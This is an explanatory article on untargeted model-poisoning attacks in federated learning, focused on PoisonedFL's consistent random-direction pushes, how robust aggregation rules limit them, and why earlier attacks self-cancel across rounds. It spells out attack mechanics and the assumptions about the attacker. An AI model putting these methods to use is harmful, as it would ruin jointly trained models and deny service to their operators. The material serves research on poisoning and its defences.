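# Untargeted poisoning attacks that displace model parameters along random directions

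## What is untargeted poisoning of a jointly trained model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where a keyboard can learn to predict the next word from what people type while the text stays on the phone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a benchmark study of attacks and defences, that Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit ratings at the Chinese bank WeBank all use the method.

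The server in such a system changes its model using updates from machines it does not control. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that "send corrupted updates" as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their work. In untargeted poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the clients deliberately sends harmful updates so that the finished model gets ordinary inputs wrong in general, without aiming for a particular input or wrong answer.

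Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) proposed a form of this attack called PoisonedFL in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. The attacker picks a random direction in the model's parameter space and pushes the model that way in every round of training. The direction is unrelated to the model's task, but Xie, Fang and Gong observed that moving an accurate model far enough along a random direction reduces its accuracy to about the level of guessing.

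### One round, and the sum of all rounds

A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers, called its parameters. Even the small digit-recognising network that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 of them. The vector $w$ has one entry for each parameter. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current global model, $w^{t-1}$, to all clients or to a random selection of them.
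2. Client $i$ starts from $w^{t-1}$ and trains on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, a run of small steps that each aim to lower the error on a handful of examples. It arrives at a local model $w_i^t$ and sends the server the difference, its model update $g_i^t = w_i^t - w^{t-1}$.
3. The server turns all these updates into a single one by means of a function, the aggregation rule (AR), and adds the result to the global model:

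$$g^t = \mathrm{AR}(g_1^t, \dots, g_n^t), \qquad w^t = w^{t-1} + g^t$$

The original aggregation rule is averaging, known as FedAvg. In the version by McMahan and colleagues, clients send whole local models and the server averages them, weighting each by its client's number of training examples. Because the weights add up to one, this gives the same result as averaging the updates and adding the average to $w^{t-1}$. McMahan and colleagues found that the success of averaging depends on the models' common starting point. When they trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images from different random starts, the average was a bad model. When both recognisers began from the same random start, the average did better on the full training set than either original model.

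The update equation also fixes where training ends. Rearranged, it reads $w^t - w^{t-1} = g^t$. Add up these differences for rounds 1 to $T$, and every intermediate model occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them drop out. What remains is

$$w^T = w^0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g^t$$

The final model is the initial model plus the total displacement, which is the sum of all aggregated updates. This holds for every aggregation rule and any mix of honest and dishonest clients. Small pushes on a parameter therefore add up if they keep the same sign. If an attacker shifts one parameter by 0.001 in the same direction every round, the attacker contributes 6 to that parameter's total displacement after 6,000 rounds, the length of training that Xie and colleagues used for handwritten digits. If the sign alternated, the contribution would be zero. Genuine clients' updates enter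 the same sum, and since those clients train from the displaced model, they may undo part of the push.

### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

Zhang and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by goal and by point of entry. In terms of goals, untargeted attacks are usually contrasted with backdoors. A model with a backdoor performs normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Their example is a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed-limit sign.

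A backdoor is useful only while nobody notices it, so the attacker has to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Untargeted poisoning instead lowers that accuracy, and an operator who tests the model will see the drop. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the harm as denial of service, since the operator eventually abandons the model.

An attacker can tamper with a client's training examples and let the client train as usual (data poisoning), or write the client's update directly (model poisoning). A push in a random direction is model poisoning, and the client that sends it needs no training data. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) points out that data poisoning also works by inducing a malicious update.

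The poisoning discussed here happens through training. The attacker never edits the server's copy of the model directly, and every change to that copy passes through the aggregation rule. An attacker with access to the machine that holds a finished model could also corrupt its parameters directly, but Bareilles and colleagues list attacks on the model itself separately from attacks during training.

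### What the attacker controls and sees

An attacker can obtain malicious clients by compromising the devices of genuine participants, who have real data, or by registering fake clients that the attacker creates and runs. Xie and colleagues assume fake clients, arguing that software can imitate many phones on one computer. How many fake clients a running service would admit is an empirical question. Their standard experiment has 1,200 genuine clients and "20% of fake clients", meaning 20% of the genuine number, which is 240 fakes, or one sixth of all participants.

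Such an attacker sees little beyond the global models that the server sends to the fake clients for training. Subtracting one global model from the next gives the attacker the aggregated update. In the standard experiment, the server picks a random tenth of all clients each round, so on average about 24 of the 240 fake clients take part, and a round without any is very unlikely. The attacker does not see the genuine clients' training data, local models or individual updates, and does not know which aggregation rule the server uses as a defence.

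This attacker is far weaker than the one most of the theory assumes. Researchers on distributed systems call a machine Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) let Byzantine machines send any message, collude, and know everything about the system and the learning algorithm. A guarantee against that attacker also covers fake clients if its other assumptions hold. Many published attacks also assume a stronger attacker than PoisonedFL does. When Xie and colleagues compared PoisonedFL with seven earlier attacks, they gave five of them the updates of all genuine clients, and two of those five the aggregation rule too.

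### The aggregation rules

Plain averaging offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates linearly, with any fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious worker can make the result equal to any chosen vector. The worker subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the chosen vector and divides by its own weight. This requires knowledge of the other updates, which a fake client lacks, but a fake client can still spoil the average by sending one enormous update.

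Researchers have therefore proposed rules that limit what a minority can do. Four of them lend themselves to a small example.

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the median of the values that the clients sent for it.
- The trimmed mean also goes parameter by parameter. It discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest.
- Multi-Krum judges whole updates. It gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours among the other updates, and averages the updates with the lowest scores. (Krum, the older version, keeps only the single best one.)
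- Norm bounding scales down every update whose length exceeds a threshold $M$, leaves its direction alone, and then averages. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the clipped update as $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / M)$.

For example, five clients might send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for a single parameter. The first four are genuine and average 1.05.

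| Rule | Aggregated value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.84 |
| Median | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean (one value removed at each end) | 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum (four updates kept) | 1.05 |
| Norm bounding ($M$ = 1.05) | 1.01 |

The mean is about ten times too high, and the fifth client could move it to any value by submitting a different number. The other rules give results close to 1.05. Multi-Krum discards the 50 because its nearest neighbour is 48.8 away. Norm bounding reduces the 50 to 1.05, but its result is slightly low because the threshold also clips the genuine 1.1 and 1.2.

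The fifth client still has some influence. Had it sent −50, the median and the trimmed mean would both have been 1.0 instead of 1.1. It can no longer choose the size of the error, but it can still choose which side of the honest average the result falls on. Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule removes this kind of influence completely. They measure a rule's worst-case error as the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, this ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$ for any rule. For 240 fakes among 1,440 clients, the minimum is 0.25, which corresponds to an error half as large as the typical spread of the honest updates. The bound applies to an all-knowing attacker in a single round. PoisonedFL relies on the remaining influence pointing the same way in every round.

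The same work contains the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense. The proof came nearly nine years after Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, and long after practitioners had come to prefer Multi-Krum.

Three more defences can't be illustrated with a single coordinate. FLTrust gives the server its own small, clean dataset (100 or 200 examples in the experiments of Xie and colleagues). Each round, the server computes an update from this data, rescales all client updates to the same length, and weights each by how closely its direction agrees with that of the server's update. Updates that point away from the server's get weight zero. FLAME groups the clients by the angle between their submissions and discards suspicious groups. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds random noise. FLCert is an ensemble built on top of another aggregation rule. It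 splits the clients into groups (ten in the same experiments), trains a separate global model for each group, and combines their predictions by vote.

Apart from FLCert, these are all memoryless rules, meaning they use only the updates from the current round. FLCert is usually built on a memoryless rule.

Some of the rules also need information that a real server would have to estimate. In their simulations, Xie and colleagues had the trimmed mean remove as many values at each end as there were fake clients, and set the norm threshold to the average length of the genuine updates. An operator under attack would not know either figure, so in this respect the tests make the defences look more effective than they would be in practice.

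Defending the model is also harder when the server cannot see individual updates. Updates leak information about the data behind them, so federated systems can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides each update from the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, noted that this makes it provably impossible to spot an anomalous client unless the protocol itself includes the check. An operator therefore cannot just add a median or a distance test to such a system. Some later schemes do include a check, such as *ByzSecAgg* (2023), which builds Multi-Krum into secure aggregation.

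### When a model counts as ruined

The usual measure of damage is the testing error rate, the share of test inputs that the global model misclassifies. A model is useless once its error rate reaches that of random guessing, which is $1 - 1/K$ for $K$ classes, or 90% for ten. The table lists this random-guessing rate beside the error rates that Xie and colleagues measured with plain averaging and no attacker.

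| Dataset | Classes | Error of random guessing | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 90% | 2.11% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 90% | 14.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10 | 90% | 34.16% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 100 | 99% | 8.67% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 62 | 98.4% | 25.67% |

Error rates before an attack differ a lot between datasets, so the error rate after an attack means little without the one before it. An error rate of 40% would mean a severe loss of accuracy on MNIST but a mild one on CIFAR-10.

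The error rate of random guessing is also a rougher yardstick than it looks, because a ruined network usually seems to give the same answer to every input rather than guess at random. On a test set with equally many examples of each class, a constant answer produces the same error rate as guessing would on average. An error rate of exactly 90.00% recurs in the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST results of Xie and colleagues, where real guessing would vary by a few tenths of a point. On FEMNIST, some characters are much more common than others, so a constant answer can do better than guessing. The error rate there stops at 95.17% under several quite different attacks, three points below the rate for guessing, though the model is probably just as useless.

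## When does moving a model along a random direction ruin it?

A trained network still works after small random changes to its parameters but fails after large ones. How far the parameters can move before it fails depends on the shape of the loss, the number that training minimizes. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, where each setting of the parameters is a place and the loss is its height. Training moves the model downhill until it sits near the bottom of a valley, and a random push moves it some way up the side.

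### Small pushes

Suppose a push changes each of a model's $d$ parameters by either $+e$ or $-e$. The displacement is then $e\,s$, where $s$ is a random sign vector, a list of +1s and −1s each drawn with equal chance. For small $e$, the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss $L$ gives

$$L(w+es)-L(w)\;\approx\; e\sum_j s_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\;+\;\frac{e^2}{2}\sum_{j,k}s_j s_k H_{jk}$$

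The first sum contains the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along each parameter. The second contains the Hessian $H$, the $d \times d$ table of second derivatives. A diagonal entry $H_{jj}$ is the curvature along parameter $j$, which is how quickly the slope along $j$ changes as that parameter moves. An off-diagonal entry $H_{jk}$ is how quickly that slope changes as parameter $k$ moves.

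Now average over all possible sign vectors. Each $s_j$ is as often −1 as +1, so the gradient term averages to zero. The product of two different signs also averages to zero, but $s_j^2$ is always 1. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w+es)-L(w)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{e^2}{2}\sum_j H_{jj}\;=\;\frac{e^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace, written $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The trace can't be negative at a minimum of the loss, so a small random push from a minimum raises the loss on average or leaves it flat. Doubling $e$ quadruples the rise. If the parameters move by different distances $e_j$, chosen independently of the signs, the expected rise is half the sum of $e_j^2 H_{jj}$.

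### The worst-case direction

An attacker who knew the gradient could do much more damage over the same distance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two cases for pushes of a fixed length $r$. (A sign push has length $e\sqrt{d}$.) If the gradient has length $G$, then for small $r$:

- the worst-case direction raises the loss by about $rG$;
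- a random direction raises it on average by an amount of the order of $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$.

Halving the length of the push halves the worst-case damage but cuts the damage from a random push to a quarter. That damage is also divided by $d$, because a random push spreads its length over all directions, including the many in which the loss hardly changes.

The same theorem gives the distribution of the overlap between a random direction and the gradient, which is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the digit-recognising network of McMahan and colleagues, that is roughly 1/1,290. The random direction is as likely to point toward lower loss as toward higher loss.

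At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the worst-case direction is the one with the highest curvature. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and they add up to the trace. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, by Tang, Gu and colleagues, reports that earlier studies of trained networks had found a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero.

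A hypothetical model with such a spectrum might have a million parameters, with ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest zero, so that the trace is 1,000. A push of length $r$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 raises the loss by $50r^2$. A random push of length $r$ raises it by $0.0005r^2$ on average, or 1/100,000 as much. The random push would have to be about 316 times as long to do equal damage, if the expansion still holds at that distance.

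A fake client without training data has no direct way to compute the gradient, so it cannot simply choose the worst-case direction. It can choose a random direction without any information, but it must then move the model farther to do the same damage.

### Where the expansion stops being valid

The expansion is accurate only near the starting point, but the attack depends on much larger displacements. A network multiplies its input by the weights of one layer after another, so changing all layers at once adds terms that are products of the changes. In a chain of ten equal weights, increasing each weight by 10% multiplies their product by 2.59, close to the 2.45 that a second-order expansion gives. Doubling each weight multiplies the product by 1,024, while the expansion gives 56.

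Measurements on a real network show a similar departure. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) added normally distributed noise to language models, drawn separately for each parameter. (The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*.) The noise scale is the standard deviation of this noise. To second order, the noise has the same average effect as a sign push with $e$ equal to the noise scale. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the loss rose roughly with the square of the noise scale up to 0.01 and much more steeply after that.

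The trace therefore explains why small random pushes are harmless, but it does not give the distance at which a model fails, which has to be found by experiment.

### Measured distances

Sun and colleagues ran such experiments in 2020 on five combinations of network and task. When they limited the largest change to any parameter, their random corruption moved every parameter by $e$ with a random sign, which is exactly a random sign displacement. For comparison, they also moved every parameter by $e$ in the direction given by the gradient, which approximates the worst case.

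| Network and task | No push | Random, $e$ = 0.01 | Random, $e$ = 0.1 | Gradient, $e$ = 0.001 | Gradient, $e$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 72.5% | 30.3% | 0.1% | 22.2% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 94.3% | 75.1% | 10.0% | 36.1% | 10.0% |
| Small feed-forward network, sentence parsing (accuracy) | 87.3% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 6.1% |
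| Transformer, German–English translation (BLEU score) | 35.33 | 34.82 | 0.00 | 33.62 | 0.17 |
| LSTM, predicting the next word (log perplexity, lower is better) | 4.25 | unchanged | 4.43 | unchanged | 4.52 |

A random push of size 0.001 changed all five scores by less than 0.1 percentage points. At size 0.1, four of the five models did no better than guessing, which scores 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 10.0% on CIFAR-10. The gradient-based push harmed ResNet-34 more at 0.001 than the random push did at 0.01.

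The distance needed to ruin a model varies widely between networks. At $e$ = 0.01, ResNet-34 lost more than half of its ImageNet accuracy, while the Transformer lost half a BLEU point. The LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, still worked at $e$ = 0.1. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, rose only from 70 to 84. At $e$ = 1, its log perplexity reached 32.21. Choosing uniformly from the dataset's 10,000-word vocabulary would give 9.21, so the model was assigning almost no probability to the right word.

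The same architecture also failed sooner on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This is probably because ImageNet has 999 incorrect classes instead of nine, so a smaller disturbance is enough for one of them to score higher than the correct class.

Sun and colleagues also restricted the push to 100 randomly chosen parameters. ResNet-34 kept its ImageNet accuracy when each of the hundred moved by 1, but fell to 0.2% when each moved by 10, a displacement of length 100. ResNet-34 has about 21.8 million parameters. Pushing all of them by 0.01 gives a length of 47 and reduced accuracy to 30.3%, while pushing them by 0.1 gives a length of 467 and reduced it to 0.1%. Total length thus predicts the damage fairly well however many parameters the push is spread across, as the second-order estimate would suggest, even though these distances are beyond the range where that estimate is valid.

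A random displacement must be much longer than a worst-case one to do the same damage. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-based displacement of length 0.5 reduced ResNet-34's accuracy to 13.77%, while a random displacement of about 46, some ninety times as long, left it at 75.1%.

### Weight scale and normalisation layers

The effect of a push of 0.01 depends on how large the weights are. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A random push that changes each weight by about $e$ adds a small term of random sign to this sum for each input. If the weights have typical size $u$ and no particular pattern, the ratio of added noise to original signal is about $e/u$.

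ResNet-style networks are commonly initialised with weights whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/m}$. In the main layers of ResNet-34, $m$ runs from 576 to 4,608, so the initial standard deviation falls from 0.059 to 0.021. A push of 0.001 then adds noise equal to 2 to 5% of the signal in each layer, a push of 0.01 adds 17 to 48%, and a push of 0.1 adds 170 to 480%. These percentages are only a guide because training changes the weights, but they fit the ImageNet results well. The model was undamaged at 0.001, heavily damaged at 0.01 and ruined at 0.1. Larger trained weights could also explain why the LSTM withstood larger pushes, though we can't tell from the scores alone.

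Raw distances can also mislead when comparing models whose weights differ in scale. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. But a push of fixed size to the second layer is now ten times as large relative to that layer's weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) corrects for this by scaling random directions to the size of the weights in each part of the network. It defines a trained model's basin as the region where the training loss stays below a threshold, 0.1 for most tasks, and estimates the basin's volume from 500 of these directions. The trends were the same with only 50.

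Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size and then apply a learned scale and shift. Sun and colleagues found these the most fragile part of both ResNet-34 and the Transformer. They suggest that a small error in scale or shift disturbs everything downstream. Convolution layers were the next most fragile, perhaps because a network applies each of their weights at every position in the image. However, these tests changed ten parameters at a time in the direction of the gradient, so they show where a well-informed attacker would do most harm. The order may differ for a random push. The learned scales in normalisation layers usually start at 1, so a push of 0.01 changes them by about 1%, a far smaller relative change than the same push makes to convolution weights.

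The convolutional networks that Xie and colleagues attacked have no normalisation layers, so their results can't show whether such layers make an attack along a random direction easier or harder. The older experiments do show that normalisation doesn't fully protect a model, because ResNet-34 and the Transformer both have it and both collapsed at 0.1.

### Does size protect a model?

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening a network greatly reduces the damage from a random perturbation. The paper's explanation is that a perturbation of fixed total length is spread over more parameters, so each one moves less. A square layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $m^2$ weights, so a perturbation of length $r$ moves each by $r/m$. With weights of the usual initial size, the noise-to-signal ratio is $r/\sqrt{2m}$, which falls as the layer widens.

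The opposite follows if the push per parameter is fixed. The ratio is then $e\sqrt{m/2}$, which grows with width because wider layers start with smaller weights. Whether width helps against an attacker should therefore depend on what the defence limits. Under norm bounding with the same threshold, a wider network receives a weaker push on each parameter. The coordinate-wise median doesn't limit the total length of the push, so that length can grow with the number of parameters.

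Chen and colleagues found that larger language models withstand more random noise. Their noise scale applies to each parameter, so the total length of the displacement grows with the model, and the result cannot be explained by a fixed length being spread over more parameters. By the simple formula for a single layer, larger models should be more fragile. Large trained models must have another source of resistance, perhaps that many of their parts do overlapping work.

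### Why accuracy falls suddenly

Chen and colleagues describe the landscape around a language model's trained parameters as a basin. As the parameters move in a random direction, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stay almost level up to a certain distance, then collapse. Pre-training, the long first phase on general text, creates a basin of basic language ability. Later fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for specific skills such as mathematics, coding or refusing harmful requests. A random push should therefore destroy those skills before it destroys the ability to write sentences. Along worst-case directions, performance falls steeply from the start.

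The likelihood, the probability that a model gives to a text, changes smoothly over the same distances. Scores show a plateau and a cliff because they depend only on which answer comes first, not on the size of its lead. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 3 points, and a push adds normally distributed noise to that lead. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the answer changes in 0.13% of cases. At 3 it changes in 16%, and at 10 in 38%.

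The effect is sharper when answers are long. If a solution takes 200 steps and each step has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, 82% of solutions avoid one, but at a 2% chance per step, fewer than 2% do. An operator who tracks only accuracy may therefore see no change until the model is nearly ruined, even though the loss on held-out examples would already have been rising.

Chen and colleagues tested the plateau statistically on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions form a strict basin at a noise scale of 0.01. Getting 44 successes in 44 trials is enough to support this claim, because if 10% of directions failed, the chance of drawing 44 good ones in a row would be just under 1%.

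The figure of 0.01 is harder to accept. The noise range in an appendix of the same work is 0 to 0.003, and the coding score in the main table is already zero at 0.006. There is good evidence for a plateau, but its width is less certain and evidently differs between skills.

### Training for resistance

Training itself can widen the basin. The oldest method is random weight perturbation, in which the trainer adds noise to the parameters while the network learns. The derivation above shows why this should work. A network trained to keep its average loss low under noise of scale $\sigma$ is in effect minimising

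$$L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

and so pays a penalty for exactly the curvature that makes random pushes harmful. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which sets out to train models that withstand large internal perturbations, traces the idea back to work by An in 1996. For most of that time, the aim was better performance on new data. Bisla and colleagues, for example, used noise in 2022 to smooth the loss landscape. The same review cites a theoretical link that Möllenhoff and Khan established in 2023 between random perturbation and sharpness-aware minimisation, a popular technique that trains against the worst nearby direction.

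Sun and colleagues tried a worst-case version of the training, which penalizes the size of the gradient. ResNet-34's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.26% to 96.12%. After a damaging push of length 0.2, the specially trained network still scored 87.92%, against 71.44% for the normal one. At a length of 0.5, the scores were 21.42% and 13.77%, so the advantage hardly mattered. Against an attacker who pushes in every round, a wider basin would mainly delay the damage.

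### From a noisy model to a poisoned one

Xie and colleagues connect these landscape studies to federated learning. They took an accurate model for the Purchase dataset, a fully connected network trained with the median rule and no attacker, and added noise of increasing length along a random direction. They plotted testing error against noise length and based on this curve their observation that a large enough random push ruins a model. The median rule was used only in the earlier training, so it plays no part in the damage. The curve covers one small network and one dataset, but the results of Sun and colleagues on much larger networks make the general pattern credible.

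The choice of signs seems to matter little. When Xie and colleagues repeated their full attack on CIFAR-10 with six random sign vectors, the final error rate was between 88.94% and 90.00% under norm bounding and between 80.68% and 86.59% under FLAME. We would expect this if nearly all random directions are alike.

A large random push may also explain why ruined networks tend to give the same answer to every input. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so their outputs have a positive average that is common to all inputs. The push acts on this common part to add the same constant term to the next layer for every input. Once that term is larger than the differences between inputs, it probably determines the answer by itself.

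A long displacement can be harmless. Honest training moves a model far from its random starting point and improves it. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer by ten also moves the model far, but leaves every answer the same. A random direction in a space of a million dimensions has almost no overlap with these special directions. Most of a random displacement is therefore unrelated to anything the model has learned, and it does harm when it becomes comparable in size to the weights that encode what the model has learned.

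Moving the networks of Sun and colleagues along a random direction ruined them at a distance somewhere between 0.01 and 1 per parameter. Small pushes in a constant direction can add up to such distances over many rounds, but only if they build up faster than honest training removes them. The attacker also has to get these pushes through an aggregation rule that limits each round's contribution.

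## Why did earlier attacks lose their force over many rounds?

An attacker might try to overcome an aggregation rule by sending very large updates. Cao and Gong (2022) tested this as a baseline in *MPAF*, and later work calls it Random. In every round, the fake clients draw noise from a normal distribution for each parameter, multiply it by a large factor and send the result. They need no information about the genuine clients.

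Large random updates are enough to defeat plain averaging. In the MNIST tests of Xie and colleagues, the Random attack raised the error rate from 2.11% to 90.02%. Cao and Gong needed only 1% fake clients to reduce an averaged model to guessing. Under Multi-Krum, however, the error rate with Random was 2.55%, compared with 2.13% without an attack. It was 2.67% with norm bounding and 3.02% with the trimmed mean. Under the median it was 3.66%, lower than the 4.72% that Xie and colleagues measured without an attack.

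Multi-Krum discards such outlying updates, while the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding still let them shift the model slightly in each round. But the Random attack draws new noise every round, so the direction of these shifts keeps changing.

### How pushes add up

Suppose the part that gets through moves one parameter by $b$ in each of $T$ rounds. If the sign never changes, the parameter moves by $Tb$. If each round's sign is an independent coin toss, the average total is zero. The variances of independent steps add up, so the total has variance $Tb^2$ and a typical size of

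$$b\sqrt{T}$$

Over the 6,000 rounds of the MNIST experiments, a steady push adds up to $6{,}000b$, while a random one adds up to about $77b$. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the steady total but increases the random one by only 41%.

With $b$ = 0.0001, the total displacement per parameter is 0.6 if the push keeps the same direction and 0.0077 if its direction changes. The first is well above the 0.1 that ruined most of the networks Sun and colleagues tested, and the second is below the 0.01 that did some of them little harm. The change in direction alone could therefore determine whether the same small push ruins a model or leaves it nearly unharmed.

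Genuine training, however, pulls displaced parameters back. In a simple model, each round removes a fixed fraction $k$ of the displacement. Under a steady push of size $b$ per round, the displacement levels off at $b/k$, where each round's correction equals the push. Under a random push of the same size, it levels off at a typical size of about $b/\sqrt{2k}$. If $k$ is 0.001, these limits are $1{,}000b$ and $22b$. The steady push still moves the parameters much farther, but because its effect is now limited, a very small one may never do harm.

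### What the other attacks push towards

Cao and Gong suspected that two baselines, Random and the history attack, were weak because their deviations cancel out between rounds. In the history attack, fake clients send the reverse of the global model's change since the previous round. If the attack succeeds in one round, its effect becomes part of the change that the fake clients reverse in the next.

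Their solution, MPAF, gives all rounds the same destination. The attacker chooses a bad model, for example one with random parameters, and in each round the fake clients send

$$\lambda\,(w_{\text{bad}} - w^{t-1})$$

where $\lambda$ is a large scaling factor. The aim is to make the final global model as close as possible to $w_{\text{bad}}$, so Cao and Gong were already treating the whole of training as one problem. On the Purchase dataset, with the trimmed mean and 10% fake clients, MPAF reduced accuracy by 32%, while the two baselines managed at most 4%.

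Most other attacks use information from genuine clients. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, push against whatever direction training would take. Let $s_j$ be +1 if parameter $j$ would increase this round without an attack, and −1 if it would decrease. The attacker then chooses the malicious submissions to maximise

$$s^{\top}(w_{\text{clean}} - w_{\text{attacked}})$$

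where the two models are the ones the server would produce without and with the attack. The attacker solves this problem again in every round. In the strongest version, the attacker sees every genuine client's model. In a weaker one, the attacker has compromised some real devices and estimates $s$ from their data.

Unlike Random, *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) keeps the change small. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the genuine values and submits $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, with $z$ small enough for the result to fall among the genuine values. If all workers have similar data, the attacker can make these estimates from the corrupted workers' data alone.

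Min-Max and Min-Sum also keep the malicious update within the spread of the genuine ones, but they measure distances between whole updates. Min-Max keeps the malicious update no farther from any genuine update than the two most distant genuine updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of its squared distances to the genuine updates. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report that attacks of this family commonly take their direction from the genuine updates too, for example by reversing them.

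The table shows how these attacks performed on MNIST when Xie and colleagues tested them against the trimmed mean. The error without an attack was 2.14%.

| Attack | Direction of the push | Needs genuine updates or data? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | new random direction each round | no | 3.02% |
| MPAF | towards a fixed bad model | no | 11.27% |
| Fang | against the genuine update | yes | 5.66% |
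| A Little Is Enough | slightly above the genuine average | yes | 2.82% |
| Min-Max | away from the genuine average, within the largest genuine distance | yes | 5.66% |
| Min-Sum | away from the genuine average, within a limit on summed distances | yes | 3.92% |
| PoisonedFL | one random direction throughout | no | 88.73% |

MPAF, which uses only the global models, did more damage here than any of the four attacks that use the genuine updates, so access to those updates did not make up for the lack of a steady direction.

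### The flipping rate

Xie and colleagues checked whether malicious updates were cancelling each other across rounds by recording the signs in those updates. A parameter counts as flipped if its sign in the malicious update differs from its sign in the previous round's malicious update. The flipping rate is the share of flipped parameters, averaged over the fake clients. It is 0% for a fixed direction and about 50% for a direction redrawn every round.

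Xie and colleagues measured the flipping rate for MPAF and Fang on MNIST with the trimmed mean. MPAF's rate was always above 35%. Fang's was around 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, while the global model's error was high. It then climbed quickly and exceeded 40% in about the last 1,500 rounds, by which time the model had become accurate again. They call this effect self-cancellation because a push up in one round can undo a push down in the round before.

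Fang reverses the direction of the genuine updates, which may explain its pattern. Early in training, most genuine updates point the same way, so their reverse is steady too. Near the end, there is little left to learn, and the signs of the genuine updates depend largely on which examples the clients happened to draw, so the reversed updates are also noisy.

Fang and colleagues had expected deviations to accumulate over the iterations rather than fade. In their neural network tests, which lasted 2,000 iterations, the full-knowledge attack raised the MNIST error under the trimmed mean from 6% to 23%. The effect was much smaller after 6,000 rounds in the later tests, which is consistent with the attack fading, although the networks and numbers of clients also differed.

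The timing alone doesn't prove that flipping caused the recovery. As a model nears convergence, its error rate falls and its genuine updates become less steady, so both curves could simply reflect the progress of training.

Even a low flipping rate is costly if the flips are random. Suppose a parameter's sign flips with probability $p$ each round, regardless of its current sign. The typical total is then about

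$$b\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

| Chance of a flip per round | Typical total after 6,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | $6{,}000b$ |
| 1% | $770b$ |
| 10% | $232b$ |
| 35% | $106b$ |
| 50% | $77b$ |

But flips need not be random. A parameter repeatedly pushed up twice and then down once flips in two rounds out of three and still moves by $2{,}000b$. The flipping rate is also an average over parameters, so it can be 35% even if 30% of the parameters never flip.

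In MPAF, the sign of a parameter's update can flip because the parameter has reached its target value. If a parameter is 0.050 in the bad model and 0.049 in the global model, a push of 0.002 overshoots to 0.051, and the next push goes the other way. Parameters that matter little to the genuine clients' loss probably oscillate around their targets like this, while genuine training holds the important ones in place. An attack along a random direction has no target value, so its pushes don't reverse in this way.

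It is not entirely clear which model MPAF targeted in these measurements. Xie and colleagues describe it in their main text as pushing towards the initial model, but their supplement describes the target as a random model chosen by the attacker, as Cao and Gong do. If the target was the initial model, that would easily explain frequent flips from the first rounds, because the parameters start there.

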